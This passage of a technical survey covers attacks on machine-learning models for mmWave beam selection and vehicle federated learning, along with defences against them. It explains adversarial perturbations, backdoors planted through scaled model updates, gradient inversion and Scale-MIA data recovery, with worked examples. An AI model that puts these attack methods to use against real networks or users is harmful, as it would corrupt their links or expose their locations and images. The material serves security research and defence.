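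Attacks on beam-selection models grew out of earlier work on other radio models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a modulation classifier with a single crafted signal that they could add to any transmission. With a tenth of the legitimate signal's power, it halved the classifier's accuracy, a far larger drop than random noise of the same power caused. It worked almost as well when they computed it on a substitute model and shifted it randomly in time. They added the signal to a public dataset in software and did not transmit it, but they expected other learned models in the radio's physical layer to have the same weakness.

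In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction in 5G*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) tested perturbed inputs on a model that chose among 24 beams using the signal strengths of 12. In their simulation, the attacker knew the model and every signal strength. Crafted changes 20 to 40 dB below the signal caused many more errors than random noise, but at higher power the two caused comparable numbers of errors.

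They also designed an attack to slow the link as much as possible. It first tries to make the model choose the worst beam, then the second worst, and so on. Random noise could not do this reliably, since it led the model to a beam in the worse half only about 50% of the time.

Kim and colleagues stress that some of the effective changes are too small for typical hardware to resolve. This makes the attack hard to notice, but it also might not work, because a receiver that rounds its measurements could remove the change before it reaches the model.

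Attackers can also alter the camera images that some models use to select beams. Raha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Security Risks in Vision-Based Beam Prediction*, consider an attacker who has the images from a base station's camera but neither the model nor the correct beams. The correct beam is hard to tell from an image but depends largely on the user's position, so their attack uses that position in place of the missing label to compute the perturbation. They also propose a small module that filters irrelevant or altered features out of the image, and report that it increased accuracy under attack by up to 41% over the comparison models.

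### Small changes to 13 readings

Khan and colleagues ran a more detailed test of attacks on signal-strength readings. They simulated a 28 GHz base station with 32 antennas in central Boston and users at fixed positions on a grid. The station sends 32 fairly wide test beams, the user's device reports their strengths, and a small neural network at the station chooses one of 128 narrow beams. They first searched for the most informative test beams and found that 13 were enough, which take about 1 millisecond to sweep.

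The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the vector $x$ of 13 readings and ideally solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\arg\max_j f_j(x+\delta)\neq\arg\max_j f_j(x),\quad x_{\min}\le x+\delta\le x_{\max}$$

where $f_j$ is the model's score for beam $j$. The first condition requires the model to choose a different beam, and the second keeps the readings within the range of valid values. This problem has no simple exact solution, so the attack takes a single step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient $g$ of the model's loss:

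$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

The perturbation budget is a ratio to the signal, in decibels. The length of $\delta$ is 10% of that of the vector of readings at −20 dB, 32% at −10 dB and 100% at 0 dB.

The researchers tested two attackers. The first, labelled white-box in the paper's tables, knows the beam model completely but does not know that a defence is in place. The second, called black-box, does not know the model and computes the change on a substitute network. This attacker still has a big advantage, because the researchers trained the substitute on the same samples as the real model.

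Without an attack, the model chose the best beam in 90.3% of cases. The table shows how often it did so under attack, without a defence and with the three defences described below.

| Attacker and budget | No defence | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, retrained model | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, −20 dB | 79.5% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| White-box, −10 dB | 45.5% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
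| White-box, 0 dB | 4.7% | 72.4% | 85.4% | 45.3% |
| Black-box, −20 dB | 81.8% | 87.3% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Black-box, −10 dB | 47.8% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 72.6% |
| Black-box, 0 dB | 7.2% | 87.3% | 87.9% | 47.8% |

The black-box attack was almost as effective as the white-box one against the undefended model, so keeping the model secret would have helped little. Testing several beams did not help much either, since the model's top three included the best beam in only 18.8% of cases under the white-box attack at 0 dB.

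Small perturbations probably damage the link less than these figures suggest, because choosing a neighbouring beam counts as an error. The 128 beams overlap heavily. With a clear line of sight, a car at the centre of the best beam would lose only about 0.9 dB on the next beam, which would lower the ideal rate from 6.7 to 6.4 bits. Two beams away it would lose 3.9 dB, and four beams away it would receive almost nothing. Khan and colleagues report accuracy under attack but not the resulting data rate, so it is unclear how many errors were serious.

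Producing the change by radio would also be harder than adding it to simulated readings. The attacker needs to know the victim's readings to compute the gradient, then has to adjust its transmission every 0.08 milliseconds as the station moves to the next test beam. An interfering signal that is not in phase with the legitimate one can only raise a reading on average, while the computed change may need to lower some readings. The decibel figures also understate how strong the attacker's signal would have to be. The readings measure power, so raising one by 10% takes an unaligned signal with about a tenth of the test beam's power, which is −10 dB instead of −20.

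### An autoencoder that cleans the readings

The main defence is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turns the 13 readings into the means and variances of eight hidden values. The network samples from those distributions, and a decoder turns the sample back into 13 readings, which go to the beam model.

For training, Khan and colleagues gave the network both ordinary and attacked readings, with the clean version as the correct answer each time. The loss is

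$$L=\alpha\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert_2^2+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $x$ is the clean input and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the hidden distributions are from a standard bell curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. A network with only eight hidden values can do this because readings from a real position follow regular patterns. Changes that don't fit any such pattern tend to disappear in the reconstruction.

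For the "retrained model" in the table, the researchers then trained the autoencoder and beam model together, which raised accuracy under the strongest white-box attack from 72.4% to 85.4%. They compared both versions with defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first model's probabilities so that the second model's output changes less abruptly. Distillation worked well only against the smallest perturbations.

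The autoencoder was trained only on white-box attacks but did even better against black-box ones, which is evidence that it learned more than patterns specific to one model's gradients. But both attacks took a single gradient step, and an attack with many small steps would be a harder test. Khan and colleagues criticise earlier autoencoder defences for being tested with fast gradient methods, which they describe as coarse and often unsuccessful, although their own attack is of the same kind.

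Khan and colleagues also define an attacker who knows about the autoencoder but do not test one, so the 85% figure applies only to an attacker who does not know about it. An informed attacker could compute the gradient through the autoencoder and the beam model together, averaging over several random samples, and look for a change that survives the cleaning. Many published defences have failed against attacks redesigned in this way.

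The defence needs little computation, adding 0.65 milliseconds to a prediction that takes 2.83. The resulting 3.48 milliseconds is more than three times as long as the 1-millisecond sweep of 13 beams, although Khan and colleagues treat prediction time as negligible compared with sweeping. Prediction and sweeping together take about 4.5 milliseconds, 55% less than a full sweep. The reported saving of about 90% counts only the sweeping. Faster hardware could narrow this gap, and the station could keep using the old beam while it computes the new one.

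### Training a beam model between vehicles

A beam model has to learn the reflections and obstacles around one particular base station, and it becomes outdated when the surroundings change. Mashhadi, Jankowski and colleagues (2021), in *Federated mmWave Beam Selection Utilizing LIDAR Data*, therefore have the cars in each station's area train its model through federated learning, in three phases:

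1. Each car records LiDAR scans and does a full beam search for each one to find the correct answer.
2. The cars train the shared model on their own data, and the station averages their updates.
3. Every car in the area, including new arrivals, uses the finished model to choose a few beams to test.

The model's input is a top-down grid of the area. A cell holds 1 if the LiDAR detected anything in it and 0 otherwise, and special values mark the car and the station. The grid omits height, which makes the model smaller and, in the researchers' experiments, more accurate. The model outputs a score for each of 256 beam pairs.

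When trained on all the data in one place, the model had the best beam pair among its top ten in 91.2% of simulated cases. Even without testing any beams, the car would get close to 80% of the best possible data rate. Federated training was nearly as accurate, at 90.1% with 5 cars and 88.8% with 20 when each car went through its data once per round. The model has 7,462 parameters, so one update takes about 30 kilobytes. With 20 cars, the updates sent to the station totaled 12 million numbers, compared with about 4 billion for the raw scans.

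*Dynamic Adaptive Federated Learning for mmWave Sector Selection* (Pacheco, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the traffic further by grouping participants and combining only the most important layers of the model.

### A backdoor sent as an update

The station never receives the scans or the beam searches, so it cannot check whether a car's training data are correct. *Backdoor Federated Learning-Based mmWave Beam Selection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this kind of training is vulnerable to backdoors.

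In the LiDAR system above, a malicious car could copy some of its grids, mark a few extra cells beside the road as occupied, and label the copies with a pair of beams that points the wrong way. It would train on the altered and ordinary grids together, so that its model still works normally when those cells are empty. Later, the attacker would put real objects in those places. Because the grid ignores height, a low barrier could fill a cell as well as a lorry does. Any nearby car using the model might then choose a bad beam, even though its LiDAR measured the scene correctly. The attack would have to keep every good beam out of the set the car tests, which is harder if the car tests ten beams than if it uses only the top-ranked one.

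Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, distinguish attackers who alter only their training data from those who also manipulate the model update. In their survey, manipulating the update is stronger, stealthier and harder to undo than altering the data alone, but it requires more from the attacker.

The difference comes from the averaging. Suppose 20 cars take part, the station adds the plain average of their updates to the model, and the attacker wants to raise one parameter by 0.5. If the other cars' updates for that parameter are close to zero, an unscaled update of 0.5 raises it by only about 0.025. Multiplying the update by 20 raises it by about 0.5 in one round.

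However, the backdoor may not last. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, point out that later updates from honest participants dilute it until it stops working, and they design an attack meant to persist. An attacker who stays in the training group can also renew the backdoor. In 2023, Wan and colleagues knew of no widely reported attack of this kind on wireless federated learning outside research.

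### Limiting and filtering the updates

Clipping limits the size of each car's update, $g_v$ for car $v$, to a maximum $C$:

$$\tilde{g}_v=g_v\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_v\rVert}\Big)$$

With $C$ set to 1, the attacker's multiplied update of 10 shrinks to 1 and raises the parameter by 0.05. The attacker then needs ten rounds instead of one, if honest updates do not push the parameter back. Mashhadi and colleagues' system took up to 81 rounds to reach 88% accuracy with 20 cars, so an attacker might have enough rounds.

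The station can also add random noise after clipping, to hide the small influence that remains. *6G mmWave Security Advancements through Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2025) proposes adaptive noise for beam prediction. The method is based on differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can affect the result. Enough noise to remove a backdoor can also make the model noticeably less accurate.

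Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule less affected by extreme values. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Multimodal Federated Learning Framework for Intelligent Connected Vehicle*, use a trimmed mean. For each parameter, the server sorts the values from all cars, drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest, and averages the rest. If five cars send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0, the ordinary mean is 1.96. With $b = 1$, the trimmed mean is 0.23. The server must estimate $b$, the number of attackers, in advance. Another rule, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

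Wu and colleagues compared these rules on three driving datasets:

| Rule | KITTI | nuScenes | KAIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.4 | 58.7 | 67.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.8 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| Krum | 67.7 | 62.4 | 71.2 |
| Their method | 73.2 | 72.5 | 77.9 |

The method combines a trimmed mean with compressed updates and a way of aligning data from different sensors, so the trimming accounts for only part of its lead. The table is also weak evidence about backdoors, because its scores measure how well the models do their normal task, and a backdoored model can still do that task well.

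### Honest cars that look like attackers

All these rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. Mashhadi and colleagues note that a car's data depend on its route, speed and size, so honest updates often differ in traffic.

Suppose 18 of 20 vehicles stay on the main road and send values near zero for a parameter that matters only in one side street. A delivery van that serves the side street sends 0.8, because the best beam there reflects off a glass shopfront. An attacker also sends 0.8, to plant a backdoor. The station uses a trimmed mean that drops the two largest values, which removes both. This blocks the attack, but it also stops the model from learning which beam the van needs. Because the two values are identical, loosening the rule to keep the van's would also keep the attacker's.

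Krum has a similar problem because it uses one typical update in each round and ignores the rest. Clipping keeps the van's contribution but shrinks it if the unusual data produce a large update. Wan and colleagues describe these natural differences as a central difficulty in detecting attacks, and find that existing defences do reasonably well only against specific types of attack.

The federated LiDAR experiment would not have exposed this difficulty. Mashhadi and colleagues distributed the 11,000 training samples randomly among the simulated cars, so every car had a similar mixture of places and traffic. Testing robust aggregation on this data would overstate how well it works among real vehicles, some of which drive the same bus route all day.

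An attacker can also make its update look ordinary. Radio signals reach everyone nearby, and Wan and colleagues warn that a malicious participant could overhear the models that others send and build a similar one. Encryption would make this harder, but a group of attackers could still estimate what a normal update looks like from their own honest data. Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, argue that defences based on finding outliers remain vulnerable to carefully made backdoors. For swarms of drones that train without a central server, they suggest analysing the frequency content of the updates instead.

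Grouping similar vehicles, so that the station compares a van with other vans, might reduce false alarms. But in a group of four, a single attacker contributes a quarter of the average. To examine updates one by one, the station must also receive each car's update separately, which can reveal some of that car's private data.

In beam selection, the car can immediately measure how well the chosen beam works, a check that most camera models lack. If the signal is much weaker than expected, the station can fall back on a full sweep, so an attack might cause a delay of 10 or 20 milliseconds each time instead of a lasting failure. Repeated failures at the same place could also reveal a backdoor trigger. A parked lorry blocking the beam would cause the same symptoms, so the station would have to check whether full sweeps keep finding a much better beam than the one the model chose.

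## Recovering private data from the training updates vehicles send

Federated learning keeps images, positions and radio measurements in the vehicle, but a server that receives the vehicle's update can try to work out what it recorded. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes honest-but-curious servers, which follow the training rules and only analyse what they receive, from malicious servers, which also alter the model so that the updates reveal more.

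### Finding an input that gives the same gradient

Gradient inversion looks for an input that would have produced the gradient the vehicle sent. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, use the standard form:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\;1-\frac{\langle g(x),g^*\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}+\lambda R(x)$$

Here $g^*$ is the gradient that the server received and $g(x)$ is the gradient that a guess $x$ would produce. The fraction equals 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, and $R$ again penalises unnatural images. The attacker starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes $g(x)$ and adjusts the guess to improve the match, for about 10,000 iterations.

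Some models need no search. Suppose a model takes a car's position as input, and its first layer is fully connected, which means that each neuron adds up all the inputs, multiplied by weights, plus an offset called the bias. If $c$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to this sum, the gradient is $cx$ for the weights and $c$ for the bias. A car trains on one sample, recorded 120 metres east and 35 metres north of the base station, and $c$ happens to be 0.02. It sends weight gradients of (2.4, 0.7) and a bias gradient of 0.02. The server does not know $c$ in advance, but division removes it:

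$$\Big(\frac{2.4}{0.02},\;\frac{0.7}{0.02}\Big)=(120,\;35)$$

### Batches, local steps and convolutions

If the car also trains on a sample from (200, 75) with the same $c$, the gradients add up to (6.4, 2.2) and 0.04. Division then gives (160, 55), the midpoint of the two positions, where the car may never have been. If $c$ is −0.01 for the second sample, the result is (40, −5), which is not between them.

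The attack is harder when a vehicle trains for several steps before sending an update, because the server receives only the total change from steps that start from different parameters and usually use different samples. Convolutional layers, which most camera models use, apply the same few weights across an image, so their gradients mix many parts of the picture even when the batch contains a single image. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) identifies these layers, large inputs and multiple samples as the main obstacles to exact recovery methods, and proposes ways to extend the methods to these cases.

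Large batches give less protection than researchers once thought. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their sum is negative, and these neurons add nothing to the gradient for that sample. If only one sample in a batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that sample exactly. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) compute the recovered sample's share of the batch gradient and subtract it. This can leave other neurons with only one remaining sample, which can be recovered in the same way.

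When the model's first layer had 1,000 neurons, an honest-but-curious server recovered 99.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. A malicious server that adjusted the biases recovered over 90% on many datasets at batch sizes of several hundred. Unusual images, such as dark ones, tended to be recovered first, so a rare night scene might be more exposed than ordinary daytime traffic. The attack requires a fully connected first layer and a single training step, so it is more relevant to models that take a position or a few signal strengths as input than to camera detectors.

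Valadi and colleagues tested reconstruction attacks on three camera detectors under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per update and known labels. In normal training mode, the reconstructions from all three were noise or vague colour. Faint structure appeared only for YOLOv8-nano, and only when the participant computed its update in inference mode. The difference probably comes from layers that rescale their values according to the current input during training but use fixed values in inference mode.

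To test whether the search itself was at fault, the researchers moved from random noise to the true image in small steps and compared each step with ten random ones. In training mode, the best random step improved the match more than the step towards the true image in 88 to 97% of comparisons, depending on the detector. The gradient therefore did almost nothing to guide the search towards the true image.

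The test used COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and comparable tests on driving recordings are hard to find. It also excluded malicious servers and attacks that use image generators trained on similar data, so it does not rule out a stronger attack on a fleet.

### Scale-MIA: single images from a protected sum

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of all updates but not the individual ones. In a simple version, each pair of cars agrees on a random number, which one car adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose cars A, B and C have the values 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 for a parameter. A and B share the number 7, A and C share 3, and B and C share 4. A sends 0.2 + 7 + 3 = 10.2, B sends 0.5 − 7 + 4 = −2.5, and C sends −0.1 − 3 − 4 = −7.1. The random numbers cancel when the server adds these values, so it gets the correct sum, 0.6.

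*Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) recovered individual images from such a sum. In this attack, a malicious server keeps the agreed model architecture but chooses the parameters. The target is a common type of classifier, in which an encoder condenses each image into features and at least two fully connected layers use them to classify it.

1. The server collects some images of a similar kind and trains an encoder on them, together with a decoder that turns features back into images.
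2. It measures how the average feature value varies across these images.
3. It makes every neuron in the first fully connected layer compute this average, each with a different threshold. It also gives these neurons identical weights in the next layer.
4. The cars train on this model, and the server receives the sum of their updates. It subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons, divides as in the position example, and passes the resulting features to the decoder.

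Suppose two neurons have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, and two images have average feature values of 0.3 and 0.5. Both images activate the neuron with the lower threshold, but only the image at 0.5 activates the other. Subtracting the higher-threshold neuron's gradient from the lower-threshold neuron's gradient leaves the contribution of the image at 0.3. If two images fall between the same thresholds, their contributions stay mixed.

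The researchers usually simulated eight participants and counted a reconstruction as successful if its PSNR exceeded 18 dB, which means a typical error below about 32 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows success rates for a network with 1,024 neurons in the relevant layer.

| Images in the sum | CIFAR-10, one local step | CIFAR-10, five local steps | CelebA faces, one local step |
|---|---|---|---|
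| 64 | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| 256 | 85% | 80% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 45% | 37% |

The attack rebuilt 64 images in about a tenth of a second without reducing the model's final accuracy. In another test, 500 images were enough to prepare the attack, but it worked better when the preparation images resembled the targets. With images of one butterfly species, the server rebuilt 92% of the pictures of another butterfly species but only 65% of the pictures of frogs.

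None of the datasets showed traffic, and some models lack the two consecutive layers that the attack needs. The server also cannot link an image to the participant who supplied it, although a picture of someone's driveway might identify them. Shi and colleagues suggest attacking in the first rounds, when unusual parameters attract less attention. But the attack gives every weight in one layer the same value. Starting weights are ordinarily random, so a car could check for this pattern and refuse to train.

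### A typical face from confidence scores

An older attack needs neither updates nor features. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart started with a finished classifier and searched for the input that gave the highest confidence for a chosen class $c$:

$$\hat{x}_c=\arg\max_x\;f_c(x)$$

Model inversion produces an image typical of a class, not a particular training image. In face recognition, each class is one person, so the image can look like that person. For a model that recognises vans, the attack would at best produce a generic van, which would not harm anyone's privacy.

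*Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services* (2021) describes a related attack that uses a model that predicts someone's next location to reconstruct where that person has been. A navigation system that learns its driver's habits could pose the same risk if others can query its model.

### Locations in the updates of radio models

The best evidence on radio models concerns location. A signal map predicts how strong a mobile signal will be at each place, and phones or cars can train one together from their own measurements. Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps*, attacked a model that takes only latitude and longitude as inputs. Its first layer is fully connected and has a bias, so the attack recovers a weighted average of the positions in a batch:

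$$\hat{x}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\bar{g}}\,x_i$$

Here $B$ is the number of measurements, $g_i$ is the bias gradient for measurement $i$, and $\bar{g}$ is the average of these gradients. This is the same division as in the worked example.

The average position recovered from each update can reveal a lot when a car sends updates regularly. The data were real measurements from seven devices on a university campus. When the target sent an update for every hour of data, the recovered points clustered around the person's home and workplace. The leak shrank as the model improved, because the gradients approached zero. In a test that repeated the same data, the attack began to fail after about nine rounds, and the worst estimate was a kilometre off.

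Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aligned Differential Privacy for Location-Safe Federated Radio Map Construction*, found a location leak that a server can exploit without gradient matching. Their model learns the heights of obstacles on a grid. The largest gradients tend to belong to cells near the user, so the server can estimate the user's location by averaging the cells' positions, weighted by gradient size. In a simulated city area of 300 by 300 metres, this located users to within 7 to 9 metres in the first round of training and about 30 metres after 200 rounds. The attack does not reconstruct the users' channel measurements.

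None of these experiments tried to recover a device's identity. In a radio fingerprinting model, each class is one transmitter, so the confidence-based attack might produce a signal typical of that transmitter, which an impostor could try to copy, but this has not been measured.

The evidence on compressed channel reports is also thin. A car can use a neural encoder to compress its measurement of the radio channel before sending it to the base station. The station is supposed to recover the measurement with a matching decoder, so the privacy question is what an eavesdropper could learn. *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack* (2025) considers an eavesdropper who queries a transmitter, trains a decoder on the intercepted features and then listens passively. The attack reconstructs images from their features, and the paper does not show how well the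 method would work on channel reports.

Membership inference would not fill this gap, since learning that a channel recording was in the training set does not reconstruct it.

### What noise protects and what it costs

The limit that differential privacy sets has an exact definition. Let $M(D)$ be the noisy update computed from data $D$, and let $D'$ be the same data with one record added or removed. For every set of possible updates $S$, the method must satisfy

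$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows a small chance of failure. The car clips its update to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to every parameter. Bakopoulou and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\,C/\varepsilon$.

The total noise grows with the number of parameters. With $C=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon=10$, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.48. Over the 7,462 parameters of the LiDAR beam-selection model, the noise has a total length of about 42, while the update's length is at most 1. Averaging over 20 cars reduces the noise's length to about 9. In the campus test, an $\varepsilon$ of 10 hid locations well but raised the error in predicted signal strength from about 5 to about 25 decibels.

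Choosing the training data carefully reduced accuracy much less. When the phone trained on fewer than 1% of its measurements, chosen to be far apart, the attacker's average error rose from under 50 metres to about 350. Combined with several local steps, this selection hardly changed the model's accuracy, but it provides no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

Which parameters receive the noise also matters. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Radio Map Learning for Wireless Digital Twins*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 700 city maps to train a model whose input includes the transmitter's position. They compared three ways of distributing the same total amount of noise across the parameters. The table shows how far off an attacker's estimate of the transmitter's position was and how much the map's mean squared error grew.

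| Defence | Attacker's location error | Increase in map error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 m | – |
| Clipping only | 26.9 m | 4% |
| Equal noise on all parameters | 36.8 m | 49% |
| Noise only on parameters tied to location | 42.3 m | 12% |
| Noise adapted during training | 45.6 m | 7% |

The adaptive method gave the best result on both measures, but the researchers do not claim a full differential privacy guarantee for it. They also trained its noise against a stand-in for the attacker, so a different attack might work better against it.

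Tian and colleagues (2025) report that noise shaped to mislead the attacker raised the location error from about 30 metres to over 180. The strongest noise in their accuracy test raised the map's average error only from 3.81 to 4.25 decibels. But if users are spread evenly over a 300-by-300-metre square, an attacker who ignores the updates and always guesses the centre has a typical error of 122 metres. An error of 180 metres therefore means the noise pushed the estimates in the wrong direction, and an attacker who knew this could do better.

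Scale-MIA's results under differential privacy need similar caution. With a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1, the success rate for 64 images fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%. If each image really had that guarantee, an attacker who wrongly reported 1% of absent images as present could correctly identify at most about 2.7% of present ones. Clear reconstructions of most images would exceed that limit, so the noise in the test probably did not provide the stated guarantee for the update the server saw.

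There is less evidence that compressing updates protects privacy. A car might round its update or send only the largest values to save bandwidth. Rounding the gradients in the worked example to one significant figure gives 2, 0.7 and 0.02, from which the server recovers (100, 35), which is 20 metres off in one direction and exact in the other. *No More Guessing* (2026) cites an attack designed for highly compressed gradients, so a carmaker should test compression before relying on it for privacy.

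### Hidden updates can hide a backdoor

Secure aggregation has almost no effect on accuracy because the server still receives the same sum of updates. It stops an honest-but-curious server from inspecting any single car's update, but this also stops the server from finding a poisoned one. If 19 cars send values near zero for a parameter and an attacker sends 10, the sum is about 10, the same as if 20 honest cars had each sent 0.5. Trimmed means and Krum need the separate updates, so they cannot run on the sum.

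The server could instruct cars to clip their own updates, but an attacker who controls a car would ignore the instruction. Shi and colleagues cite protocols that check inputs during secure aggregation. Such checks can limit the size of an update without revealing it, but, like clipping, they do not stop an attacker who spreads a backdoor over many rounds. Wan and colleagues also list defences applied after aggregation. These remain possible because the server has the combined model, but a backdoored model can pass ordinary accuracy tests.

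A compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and compare the groups' sums. This makes a poisoned group easier to notice, but fewer samples are mixed into each sum, so individual samples are easier to recover. If 20 cars each compute one gradient from 16 samples, the sum for all the cars covers 320 samples, while the sum for a group of four covers only 64. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's ImageNet test, an honest-but-curious server recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64, compared with 12% in batches of 300 and 9% in batches of 350.
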